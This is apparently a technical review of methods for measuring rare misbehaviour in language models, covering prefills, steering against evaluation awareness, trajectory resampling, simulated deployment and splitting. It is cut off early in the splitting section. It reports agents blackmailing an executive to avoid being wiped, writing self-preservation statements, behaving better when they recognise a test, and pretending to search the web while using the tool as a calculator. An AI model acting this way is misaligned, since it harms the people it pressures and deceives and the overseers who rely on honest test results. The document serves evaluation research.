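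Models also use misleading clues to judge whether a transcript is their own. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software transcript if the work had succeeded. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on software tasks and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. A general ability to recognise one's own writing would be unlikely to produce opposite results on two kinds of transcript.

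When the researchers reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, the evaluation software appended a hidden tag of encoded metadata to each one. The normal transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the tested model could see it, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as a sign of tampering. On chat transcripts, Opus's attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On software tasks, it was 43% with the tags and 51% without them, but with 47 transcripts in each condition, that difference could easily be chance.

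### Models rarely object unprompted

All the detection figures so far come from asking models about tampering. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant reply in each of 198 existing conversations with text from another source, and gave every tested model the same material. When the researchers asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that it would score a replaced reply higher than an original one about 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini had an AUROC of 0.34, so it tended to give the original replies higher suspicion scores. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

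Open reasoning models also give reason to doubt that prefill awareness is widespread. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, both from 2025, rarely report small edits to their reasoning, such as a deleted sentence, even when the prompt warns them that someone may edit it. Many of these edits matter little, since reasoning text is repetitive and removing a sentence often doesn't change the answer. R1 detects edits more often when they contradict its instructions, for example when someone tells it to act harmfully and then inserts a resolution to behave well into its reasoning.

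Some newer models can detect subtler changes when the prompt asks about them. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) gives examples. A Qwen model detected an easy change, a sentence about the Amazon rainforest in the middle of a history question, but it also detected that the labels of the answer options had been swapped. A Kimi model identified a single paraphrased step because every other step followed the same verbal template. These are individual successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often such edits go unnoticed.

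The findings conflict less than they seem to, because detection depends on the model, on how far the text departs from the model's usual output, and on whether anyone asks the model about the text. Even models that seem unable to detect prefills can do so if the text is strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged 96% of prefills rewritten in a cutesy internet dialect, but 1% of those rewritten in capital letters with rows of exclamation marks.

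A lack of complaints about a prefill gives an evaluator little reassurance, because a model can resist the prefill without mentioning it. In the preference experiment, about 40% of the replies in which Opus resisted a prefill gave its usual answer without acknowledging the inserted position. Searching transcripts for remarks about tampering would miss all of these replies.

### What steering changes

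Steering inserts no text, so the model has no foreign style to notice. But it pushes the model's activations towards values they might never reach in normal use, and a vector meant to change one behaviour can change others. Unlike an importance-sampling estimate, a raw rate from a steered model isn't corrected for these effects.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reports that large multiples of a steering vector often produce degenerate text, which a judge can mistake for the target behaviour, for example by scoring nonsense as hallucination. The measured rate then rises even though the steering has failed. The paper's judge gave each output a second score to guard against this.

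Steering that is weak enough to leave text coherent can still have side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) steers models along traits such as openness and hallucination, which have no explicit link to refusing harmful requests, and measures how the success rate of attacks changes. If steering a model towards deceit also weakens its refusals, an evaluator may see more harmful answers but can't tell from the count which change caused them.

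Models sometimes recover from steering, as they do from prefills. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still on. Smaller models did so less often. Setting 26 of the features to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so those features seem to contribute to the recovery. Explicit restarts at a rate of 3.8% would barely affect most rates measured under steering, but this figure leaves out any quieter recovery, which was common with prefills.

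Models can also learn to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report it, using vectors for 500 concepts at six strengths spanning a 32-fold range. Detection depended on the vector's strength and direction. A model's activations can therefore carry usable evidence of steering, though a model without this training may not use it. Evaluators should not assume that steering is undetectable or that every model will detect it.

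### Steering against evaluation awareness

In safety tests, researchers most often use steering to try to remove the distortion caused by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Many models have this ability and may behave better when they recognise a test. This is a particular concern in forced tests, because an odd transcript may itself suggest a test.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom found that models that wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested tended to behave more safely. In Kimi K2.5, they found that these remarks themselves raised the refusal rate on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. The same paper cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. The wider evidence is mixed, because in some open reasoning models, inserting or deleting such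 remarks changes the answers only slightly. The remarks are also an incomplete measure of whether a model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave them out of its reasoning, which can still infer from a prompt that it is in a test.

If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, suppressing that recognition should bring its behaviour closer to what it does in deployment. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tests this on a model trained to add type hints, a form of code annotation, during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model act during evaluation as if it were deployed. The result is encouraging, but the researchers could check it because they had trained the difference into the model themselves, whereas evaluators of an ordinary model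 don't know in advance how it will behave in deployment.

Results on released models are consistent with the same idea but don't prove it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention being tested less and misbehave more. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes an Anthropic report on a later test of this kind. One evaluation-awareness vector moderately increased misbehaviour, while other such vectors and random ones had much smaller effects. The extra misbehaviour could be what the model would do in deployment, or the vector could have damaged the model.

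Random vectors help to separate these explanations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also used them, matched to its own evaluation-awareness vector, and they reproduced none of that vector's effects. But a random vector may be too easy a comparison, since it probably corresponds to nothing the model represents. Vectors built from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book is placed, are a harder comparison. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith), an AI-generated news summary, reports that they changed the blackmail rate of the open model GLM-5 as much as evaluation-awareness vectors did. Such a summary is weak evidence, but if the result holds, passing a random-vector control does not show that an effect comes from evaluation awareness.

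*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the direction of the effect also varied with the model and the task. Steering towards test awareness made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks that were plainly hypothetical, perhaps because a test makes such a task seem harmless. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* suggests another reason for the variation. When Qwen3-32B reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. A vector that suppresses both thoughts could raise or lower the compliance rate.

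### Checks an evaluator can run

The most useful control for prefills is the model's own unedited text. The evaluator runs the target model normally, cuts each rollout, sends the first part back as a prefill through the same software, and lets the model finish. Sampling an opening from the model and then a continuation from that opening is equivalent to sampling a whole rollout, so the outcomes should follow the same distribution. If the model solves a task in 50% of its ordinary rollouts, it should also solve it in 50% of the replayed ones. A fall to 40% would point to a fault in the procedure, such as hidden tags, lost reasoning or a changed tool format. Detecting a fall of that size with 80% power takes about 385 runs of each kind, which requires little compute because the outcome is common.

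The rule for where to cut must use only the text before the cut. Cutting after 200 tokens or before the third tool call is fine, as long as rollouts that never get that far are still counted, unchanged. Cutting each rollout at its midpoint breaks the rule, because the midpoint depends on the rollout's final length. The replayed runs could then differ from the originals even if the software works perfectly.

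The evaluator can use the same material to measure the false-positive rate for detection. Wang and colleagues found rates near zero for most models, but 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on earlier turns and 7.9% for Gemini 3 Flash on reasoning. The evaluator should ask the detection question in a separate copy of the conversation, after the model's reply, so that the question cannot influence the behaviour under test. Trying several wordings is also worthwhile, because Opus 4.5's score on software transcripts fell from 80% to 54% when the question did not mention insertion.

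Evaluators usually have no unforced examples of the rare behaviour, which is why they forced it. As a partial substitute, they can compare the model's replies after its own harmless text, another model's harmless text, and that other model's misaligned text. A difference between the first two sets of replies shows that authorship or style matters, and a difference between the last two shows that content matters. The comparison cannot show whether foreign authorship has a larger effect when the content is misaligned.

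Evaluators can also make the inserted text more like the model's own. Wang and colleagues had each model write its own prefills, with five of its ordinary answers as examples. Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for answer openings, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. For Sonnet 4.5, detection of inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance fell too, but by less. Having one model imitate another's style did not help in the experiment with existing conversations, and several models judged the imitations slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements. If the target's token probabilities are available, evaluators can report each prefill's log-probability to show how far off-policy it is.

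Hidden formatting needs a separate check because a transcript viewer may not show everything the model receives. The evaluator should compare the raw request that the software sends with the raw request from an ordinary rollout at the same point.

For steering, the closest equivalent to the own-text control is to run the whole procedure with the vector's strength at zero, which should reproduce the unsteered rate. The evaluator can then increase the strength in steps, scoring coherence separately and running ordinary tasks to see what else changes. At each strength, the evaluator should also test random vectors of the same size and vectors built from unrelated contrasts. If a vector for evaluation awareness raises the blackmail rate from 10% to 30%, and a vector for book placement does the same, the increase is not evidence that evaluation awareness was holding the rate down.

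## Resampling from a model's own trajectories and from recorded conversations

Resampling avoids most of the problems of inserted text because it starts from text the model wrote on its own. The evaluator keeps the first part of a real trajectory, deletes the rest and has the model write new endings. Repeating this from many points in the trajectory shows where the behaviour became likely. OpenAI does something similar with recorded user conversations. It deletes an old model's reply and has a new model write another, to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release.

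### Cutting a trajectory and regenerating the rest

The evaluator first runs the target model normally and saves the trajectories, including at least one that shows the behaviour. They then choose cut points, such as the end of every sentence of reasoning or every tool call. At each cut they keep the text before it, sample many continuations with the original settings, and have the judge mark each result. The share of continuations that show the behaviour $B$ estimates its probability given the prompt $c$ and the text so far:

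$$q_t = P(B \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Plotting $q_t$ against $t$ gives a curve for that trajectory. At $t=0$ no text is kept, so $q_0$ is the natural rate on that prompt and can be estimated by direct sampling. The curve ends at 1 or 0. Before the end, $q_t$ is the average of the possible values of $q_{t+1}$, weighted by the probability of each next token. The curve therefore rises only when the model writes a token that makes the behaviour more likely than its other options would have on average.

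Suppose an agent blackmails someone in 2% of rollouts. In one of these, the probability of blackmail when resampling from each point might stay near 2% while the agent reads its emails, rise to 15% when it notices a secret it could use, jump to 70% when it writes down a plan, and reach 99% before it starts the threatening email. The agent would then have decided on blackmail before it began writing the email that carries it out.

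Checking which sentences tend to appear in bad trajectories doesn't show which sentences cause the bad outcome. In a résumé-screening experiment, Macar and colleagues found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" coincided with a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

### When a deleted idea comes back

Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a test in which an AI agent called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. They tested four open reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts from every sentence. GPT-4.1 mini sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting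 the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Their basic measure of a sentence's influence compares the outcomes when the sentence $S_i$ stays with the outcomes when the model writes something else in its place:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $T_i$ is the replacement sentence, $p(A_{S_i})$ is the distribution over the six outcomes with $S_i$ in place, and $p(A'_{S_i})$ is the distribution after resampling. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only rollouts whose replacement differs in meaning. To check this, the researchers converted each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and required the similarity of the two embeddings to be below the median. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$, which is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are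 the same. With only two outcomes, if replacing a sentence cut the blackmail rate from 60% to 40%, the sentence's importance would be about 0.08.

All kinds of sentences looked about equally important by this measure, partly because reasoning models repeat themselves. If the evaluator removes "his affair gives me leverage", the model may write the same thing three sentences later, so the outcome hardly changes even if the idea was essential.

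The resilience score counts how many times an idea reappears after the sentence expressing it is removed. The evaluator resamples the reasoning from the target sentence onward and finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the target. If the similarity is above a threshold (again the median), they add one to the score, move to that new sentence and resample from there. They stop when no new sentence is close enough or after a set number of rounds.

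The same procedure produces rollouts from which the idea has disappeared completely. A stricter measure, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, uses only these:

$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\, T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

The condition now covers every sentence from position $i$ onwards instead of only the replacement.

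### Does self-preservation drive the blackmail?

The models often wrote sentences such as "My primary goal is survival". These had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Their importance++ was also very small, at about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmails 60% of the time and the only outcomes are blackmail and no blackmail, that corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences that set out a plan scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival work more like rationalisations for the blackmail than causes of it.

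Importance++ is biased because it selects rollouts by what the model writes after the replacement. A rollout that never mentions a plan for blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, whether or not the deleted sentence had any influence, so the high score for planning sentences is partly an artifact of this selection. The same bias would tend to raise the score for self-preservation sentences too, which makes their near-zero score more convincing.

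Such small values are also hard to measure. Even if a replacement changed nothing, two sets of 100 rollouts would differ by chance, and with two common outcomes the calculated divergence would average about 0.01. An evaluator who wants to detect smaller effects has to pool many rollouts, and should also report the divergence between two samples from the same point.

Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation occurs in these models. Removing a sentence about survival doesn't change the prompt, which still describes the planned wipe and instructs Alex to consider what its situation means for its goals. A model could act on that information without stating a wish to survive.

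### Replacing a sentence on-policy

An evaluator may want to add a particular thought to the model's reasoning, such as a doubt about the plan, and see what follows. To do this on-policy, they cut the trajectory at the chosen point, sample a batch of next sentences from the model, and keep those with the wanted meaning. The model then continues from one of these. If 3% of the candidates express doubt, collecting 20 of them takes about 670 samples, which requires little compute because each is only one sentence long.

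The 3% is useful in itself because it estimates how often the model would express doubt at that point unprompted. From a prefill test, the evaluator learns what follows a doubt but not how often one arises.

Macar and colleagues compared this method with three kinds of off-policy insertion: handwritten sentences, sentences from another model's reasoning, and sentences that the same model had written in a different rollout. The sentences were about alternatives, consequences, doubts, ethics, or pausing or questioning the plan. The off-policy insertions mostly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, but some of the resampled sentences eliminated the behaviour. The researchers inserted the sentences at the five most influential positions in each trace, and they found a similar pattern at random positions.

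They also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion. The table gives the share of insertions that the model ignored, acknowledged without changing its plan, or responded to by changing its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Ignored: blackmail | Ignored: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing |
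|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| Same model, other rollout | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |

These local differences are smaller than the differences in the final outcome. In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the immediate plan almost as often as a resampled one (64.7% versus 67.4%). So the models react to sentences they didn't write, but the reaction seems to fade before the final decision. Macar and colleagues report that off-policy insertions often seemed out of place, and that the models ignored them or quickly overrode them.

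The resampled sentences may be more effective partly because they fit their context, and not only because they are on-policy. In one example, the model speculates that the executive's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," responds directly to that idea. A handwritten sentence like "But wait, is this really the right approach?" could go almost anywhere. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of who wrote a sentence from the effect of its relevance. Macar and colleagues also had an agent write insertions with access to the model's token probabilities. These were still less effective than resampled ones, so being likely isn't enough to make a sentence as effective.

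The filter for meaning is also rough. One of the sentences listed under "consequences" is "Is there an action required for that?", which doesn't mention any consequences. In mathematics, the models ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones, though the resampled ones scored slightly higher on average local effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context than a comment on strategy does.

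### Cases where foreign reasoning changes the decision

Other experiments have found that foreign reasoning can have a large effect. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, in a text version of a grid game where the player collects a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. They combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the model's reasoning from another decision, which had led to a different move. They then added fixed text that made the model name its move at once.

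Across 396 mismatched pairs, the model gave B's move, which belonged to the transplanted reasoning, an average probability of 60% to 67%, and A's move 13% to 17%. The result was similar whether the researchers transplanted 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the chosen move in only 5.8% of cases.

The amount of inserted text doesn't by itself explain why this result differs from the blackmail results. Macar and colleagues inserted one sentence, while Okcu and colleagues replaced the whole chain, but Okcu and colleagues also found that a single foreign sentence can be enough to change the model's move. They appended a claim that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second-choice move was the correct one. Where the model had given less than 70% probability to the move it eventually made, it switched to the suggested move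 every time. Where it had given that move at least 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the move in 9.6% of cases overall.

The sentence inserted in the grid game named a specific move, while most of those inserted in the blackmail test expressed a general doubt and left the model to decide what to do about it. The model also had to answer immediately in the grid game, so it had no chance to notice a mistake, whereas in the blackmail test it could go on reasoning for many sentences.

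Reasoning models often recover from edits to their chain of thought. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine open models, including adding wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and unrelated encyclopedia text. They then sampled eight continuations from each edited chain. The models usually still reached the right answer, although the smallest was less reliable, and early edits did more harm than late ones. After most edits, the models wrote more expressions of doubt, such as "wait", for about five sentences and then continued as usual.

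Even a long stretch of another model's reasoning did little harm in this study. QwQ-32B took over reasoning that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun, with an edit about 30% through. At least five of its eight continuations were correct on 97.1% of the problems, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own edited reasoning. However, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved. A model can check a wrong step in such a problem against the question, but it has no similar way to check whether blackmail is a good plan.

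Paraphrasing all the reasoning up to the cut did the most harm of any edit, although it changed the content least. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style. Sentences expressing doubt made up 7.6% of what followed, compared with 15.3% in unedited reasoning, and accuracy fell. An evaluator who paraphrases a trajectory to tidy it up could change the model's later behaviour without changing any facts.

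Longer insertions can also have a cumulative effect that persists through further reasoning. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each, a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then transplanted the first $i$ sentences of that chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 completions. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more sentences, usually with a gradual increase. The reasoning came from the same model and the same question, so it may have been plausible enough that the model didn't correct it.

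The length of an insertion therefore matters in some settings, but its content and the model's chance to reconsider seem to matter at least as much. Evaluators could separate these explanations in Okcu and colleagues' setup by letting the model finish reasoning from half of the mismatched prefixes and forcing an immediate answer from the rest. If the model returned to A's move only when it could continue reasoning, recovery would account for much of the difference.

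### Why selected traces don't give a natural rate

Resampling from a rollout that ended badly gives the probability of the behaviour from that point onwards. It doesn't show how often the model reaches that point, and the choice of rollouts makes the problem worse. If $z$ is a prefix, meaning the text kept before a cut, its probability among the rollouts that show the behaviour is

$$P(z \mid c, B) = P(z \mid c)\,\frac{P(B \mid c, z)}{P(B \mid c)}$$

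If an evaluator collects only rollouts that show a bad behaviour, the sample over-represents dangerous prefixes in proportion to how often they lead to that behaviour. Suppose 1% of a model's rollouts reach a risky state by the halfway point and then show the behaviour half the time, while the other 99% show it once in a thousand times. The natural rate is about 0.6%. But 83% of the bad rollouts passed through the risky state, so resampling each bad rollout from its halfway point gives an average rate of about 42%. To get the natural rate from these branches, the evaluator also needs the probability of reaching each branch point, which splitting estimates.

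Filtering by meaning changes the distribution in a similar way. If the model would express doubt at a given point in 3% of samples, and the evaluator keeps only those samples, the resulting blackmail rate applies only to that 3%. It is still a real conditional probability for the target model, but averaging such rates over many positions doesn't produce a rate that any user would experience.

Unlike prefilling, resampling of this kind also needs a natural example to start from. The evaluator has to find one by direct sampling, and a single example may not be typical of the rest.

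### What it costs

Resampling a 150-sentence trace with 100 rollouts per sentence takes 15,000 continuations. Suppose each sentence has 20 tokens and the final answer has 300. An average continuation regenerates half of the reasoning plus the answer, which is about 1,800 tokens, so the whole trace takes 27 million. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, this costs $270. If all 80 traces in the blackmail study had been this long, resampling them would have cost about $21,600. Resampling a single 100,000-token agent trajectory at the same number of points would cost $7,500.

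With those 27 million tokens, an evaluator could instead generate about 8,200 complete rollouts, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that naturally occurs in 1 in 2,700 rollouts. So resampling is an inefficient way to look for rare behaviour, but a reasonable way to study an example that the evaluator has already found.

The curve is still noisy with a hundred rollouts per cut. Near 50%, the standard error is five percentage points for each estimate and about seven for the difference between two neighbouring estimates. Even if the true probability never changed, about seven of the 150 steps would look significant at the 5% level. The evaluator should therefore repeat the sampling around any apparent jump before interpreting it.

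The evaluator could instead start with a coarse search, running 100 rollouts at each of ten evenly spaced cuts to find the segment with the largest change. Repeatedly halving that segment, with 400 rollouts per cut, would then locate the jump. For 150 sentences, this takes about 2,600 rollouts instead of 15,000, though it can miss a rise and fall within one segment.

If the question is about a type of sentence, the evaluator can spread the rollouts over many traces. In the résumé experiment Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences into clusters and calculated the average change in the probability of a "yes" when a sentence from cluster $C$ appeared:

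$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[\,p(A_{\text{yes}} \mid \text{CoT}_{1\dots i}) - p(A_{\text{yes}} \mid \text{CoT}_{1\dots i-1})\,\big]$$

$\text{CoT}_{1\dots i}$ is the chain of thought up to and including sentence $i$. For one résumé, a remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by 7.5 percentage points. Measuring an effect this way by resampling works when both answers are common, as they were here (46% "yes" on average). With a rare behaviour, almost no continuations would show it.

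Okcu and colleagues used an approximation that takes even less compute. At each of 98,310 points, they cut the reasoning, forced an answer and read the probabilities of the four moves directly, without sampling a continuation. The resulting curve shows what the model would choose if it stopped reasoning at each point. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, so an early forced answer can be a poor guide to the eventual one. There is also no equivalent for behaviour like sabotage, which may take many steps and can't be read from one token.

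### Regenerating replies in real conversations

An evaluator can also take prefixes from recorded conversations with users. This requires no earlier example of the misbehaviour, because the evaluator samples conversations regardless of how they ended. Williams, Raymond and Carroll described the approach in a 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment before deployment*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) then tested how well it predicts the rates of misbehaviour that OpenAI later observes.

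They sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with a deployed model, Y, and keep each conversation up to that message. The candidate model, X, writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After X is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on its real conversations and compares the rates. In symbols, where $h$ is a conversation prefix and $D_Y$ is the distribution of prefixes from Y's deployment, the simulation estimates

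$$r(X \to Y) = \sum_h D_Y(h)\,P_X(B \mid h)$$

and the rate after release is

$$r(X) = \sum_h D_X(h)\,P_X(B \mid h)$$

If the graders and the software are the same, resampling from recorded conversations differs from a prefill test only in the distribution of prefixes. A prefill test uses an opening that someone chose for its content. Resampling weights each prefix by how often it occurred in real use, and any misbehavior starts in the model's own output.

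The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excludes business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from prohibited sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. They made the predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the corresponding deployment rates, though they had updated their pipeline after the model's release. The predictions for earlier models were retrospective.

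### Predicted and observed rates

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction of a behaviour's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a prediction of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

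Williams and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 predictions with two alternatives. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour and cover only prohibited content. The other assumed that each rate would match the previous model's. The table shows how many times the simulation was more accurate.

| Kinds of misbehaviour | Better than Challenging Prompts | Better than the previous model's rate |
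|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation wasn't measurably better than assuming no change (p = 0.66), so the study didn't confirm that preregistered hypothesis. The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts was only just significant (p = 0.047). For many of the kinds, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor, so "no change" was a good guess. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and those rates matter most for a decision about release.

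The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate in deployment was 35.2, or 21 times as high. If the simulation used about 200,000 replies, its estimate would be based on three or four cases, and the 95% interval would end at about 5 per 100,000, too low for chance alone to explain the error.

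The predicted and observed rates may also agree somewhat less well than they appear to. Both come from the same GPT-5 graders, so a constant rate of false positives would raise both. For a behaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies, false positives could make up most of each rate, and the two rates would then agree even if the simulation had missed the real cases. Williams and colleagues validated the graders earlier but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

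### Prefixes from an older model

A conversation with an older model is partly off-policy for a new one because the older model wrote the earlier replies, and the user's later messages respond to them. The new model might have replied differently, and the user might then have written different messages.

To measure how much the older prefixes matter, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. Comparing the results from its own conversations with its real rates isolates errors from the simulated environment, such as differences in software or tools. Comparing them with the results from GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of the older prefixes. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, and without environment errors the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

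This is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and a model from another developer might react more strongly to GPT-5.2's replies. The evidence on prefill awareness has a similar gap. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and nearly all of the traditional evaluations as tests. But GPT-5.2 had written all the replies in the simulated conversations, including the new final one, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model notices replies written by a different model.

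Prefixes from much older conversations gave less accurate but still useful predictions. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They regenerated the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues found that the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in deployment, although the old conversations contained no examples to copy.

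This isn't a strong test of off-policy text, however, because about 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so their prefixes contained at most one reply by the older model. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors, by a factor of about 37, for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools. Outside evaluators can use WildChat to study ordinary chat, but they can learn little from it about long tasks.

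### Conversations that use tools

Tools make it harder to resample an agent's work. After a cut, the new continuation may run a command that the original never ran, and the evaluator needs a realistic result for it. The files and websites may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI staff. The simulator had access to the original trajectory, a copy of the code from the same time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services. To test its realism, they asked a GPT-5.4-based model to pick the real continuation from pairs of one real and one simulated. The model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none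 of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding work in this environment, it misbehaved at rates close to those in real use. A continuation that departs far from the original is harder to simulate because the recorded tool results no longer apply. This is a particular problem for rare misbehaviour, which may begin with such a departure.

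### How rare a behaviour it can measure

Since the candidate model's replies are ordinary samples, this method has the same limits as direct sampling. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, one case is a rate of 1 in 100,000.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the selection. They add that this could still miss a failure that depends on an ability the older model lacked, because no recorded conversation would give the new model a reason to use it.

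## Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

Simulated deployment misses behaviour rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages because every conversation gets the same compute. Splitting devotes most of the compute to runs that are already partway to the behaviour. The evaluator defines stages leading up to the behaviour, estimates the probability of getting from each stage to the next, and multiplies these probabilities together. A natural rate of 1 in 10,000 might break down into four steps that each happen one time in ten, and each step would take only a few hundred runs to measure.

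The technique dates from the 1950s. Its main advantage, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015), is that it doesn't require modifying the system under study. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as two names for the same method. It classes that method as sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that carry a population of samples through successive stages.

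### Branching from the runs that get furthest

Let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ be nested events, each contained in the one before, with $F_m$ the behaviour $B$ itself. Then

$$P(B) = P(F_1)\,\prod_{j=2}^{m} P(F_j \mid F_{j-1})$$

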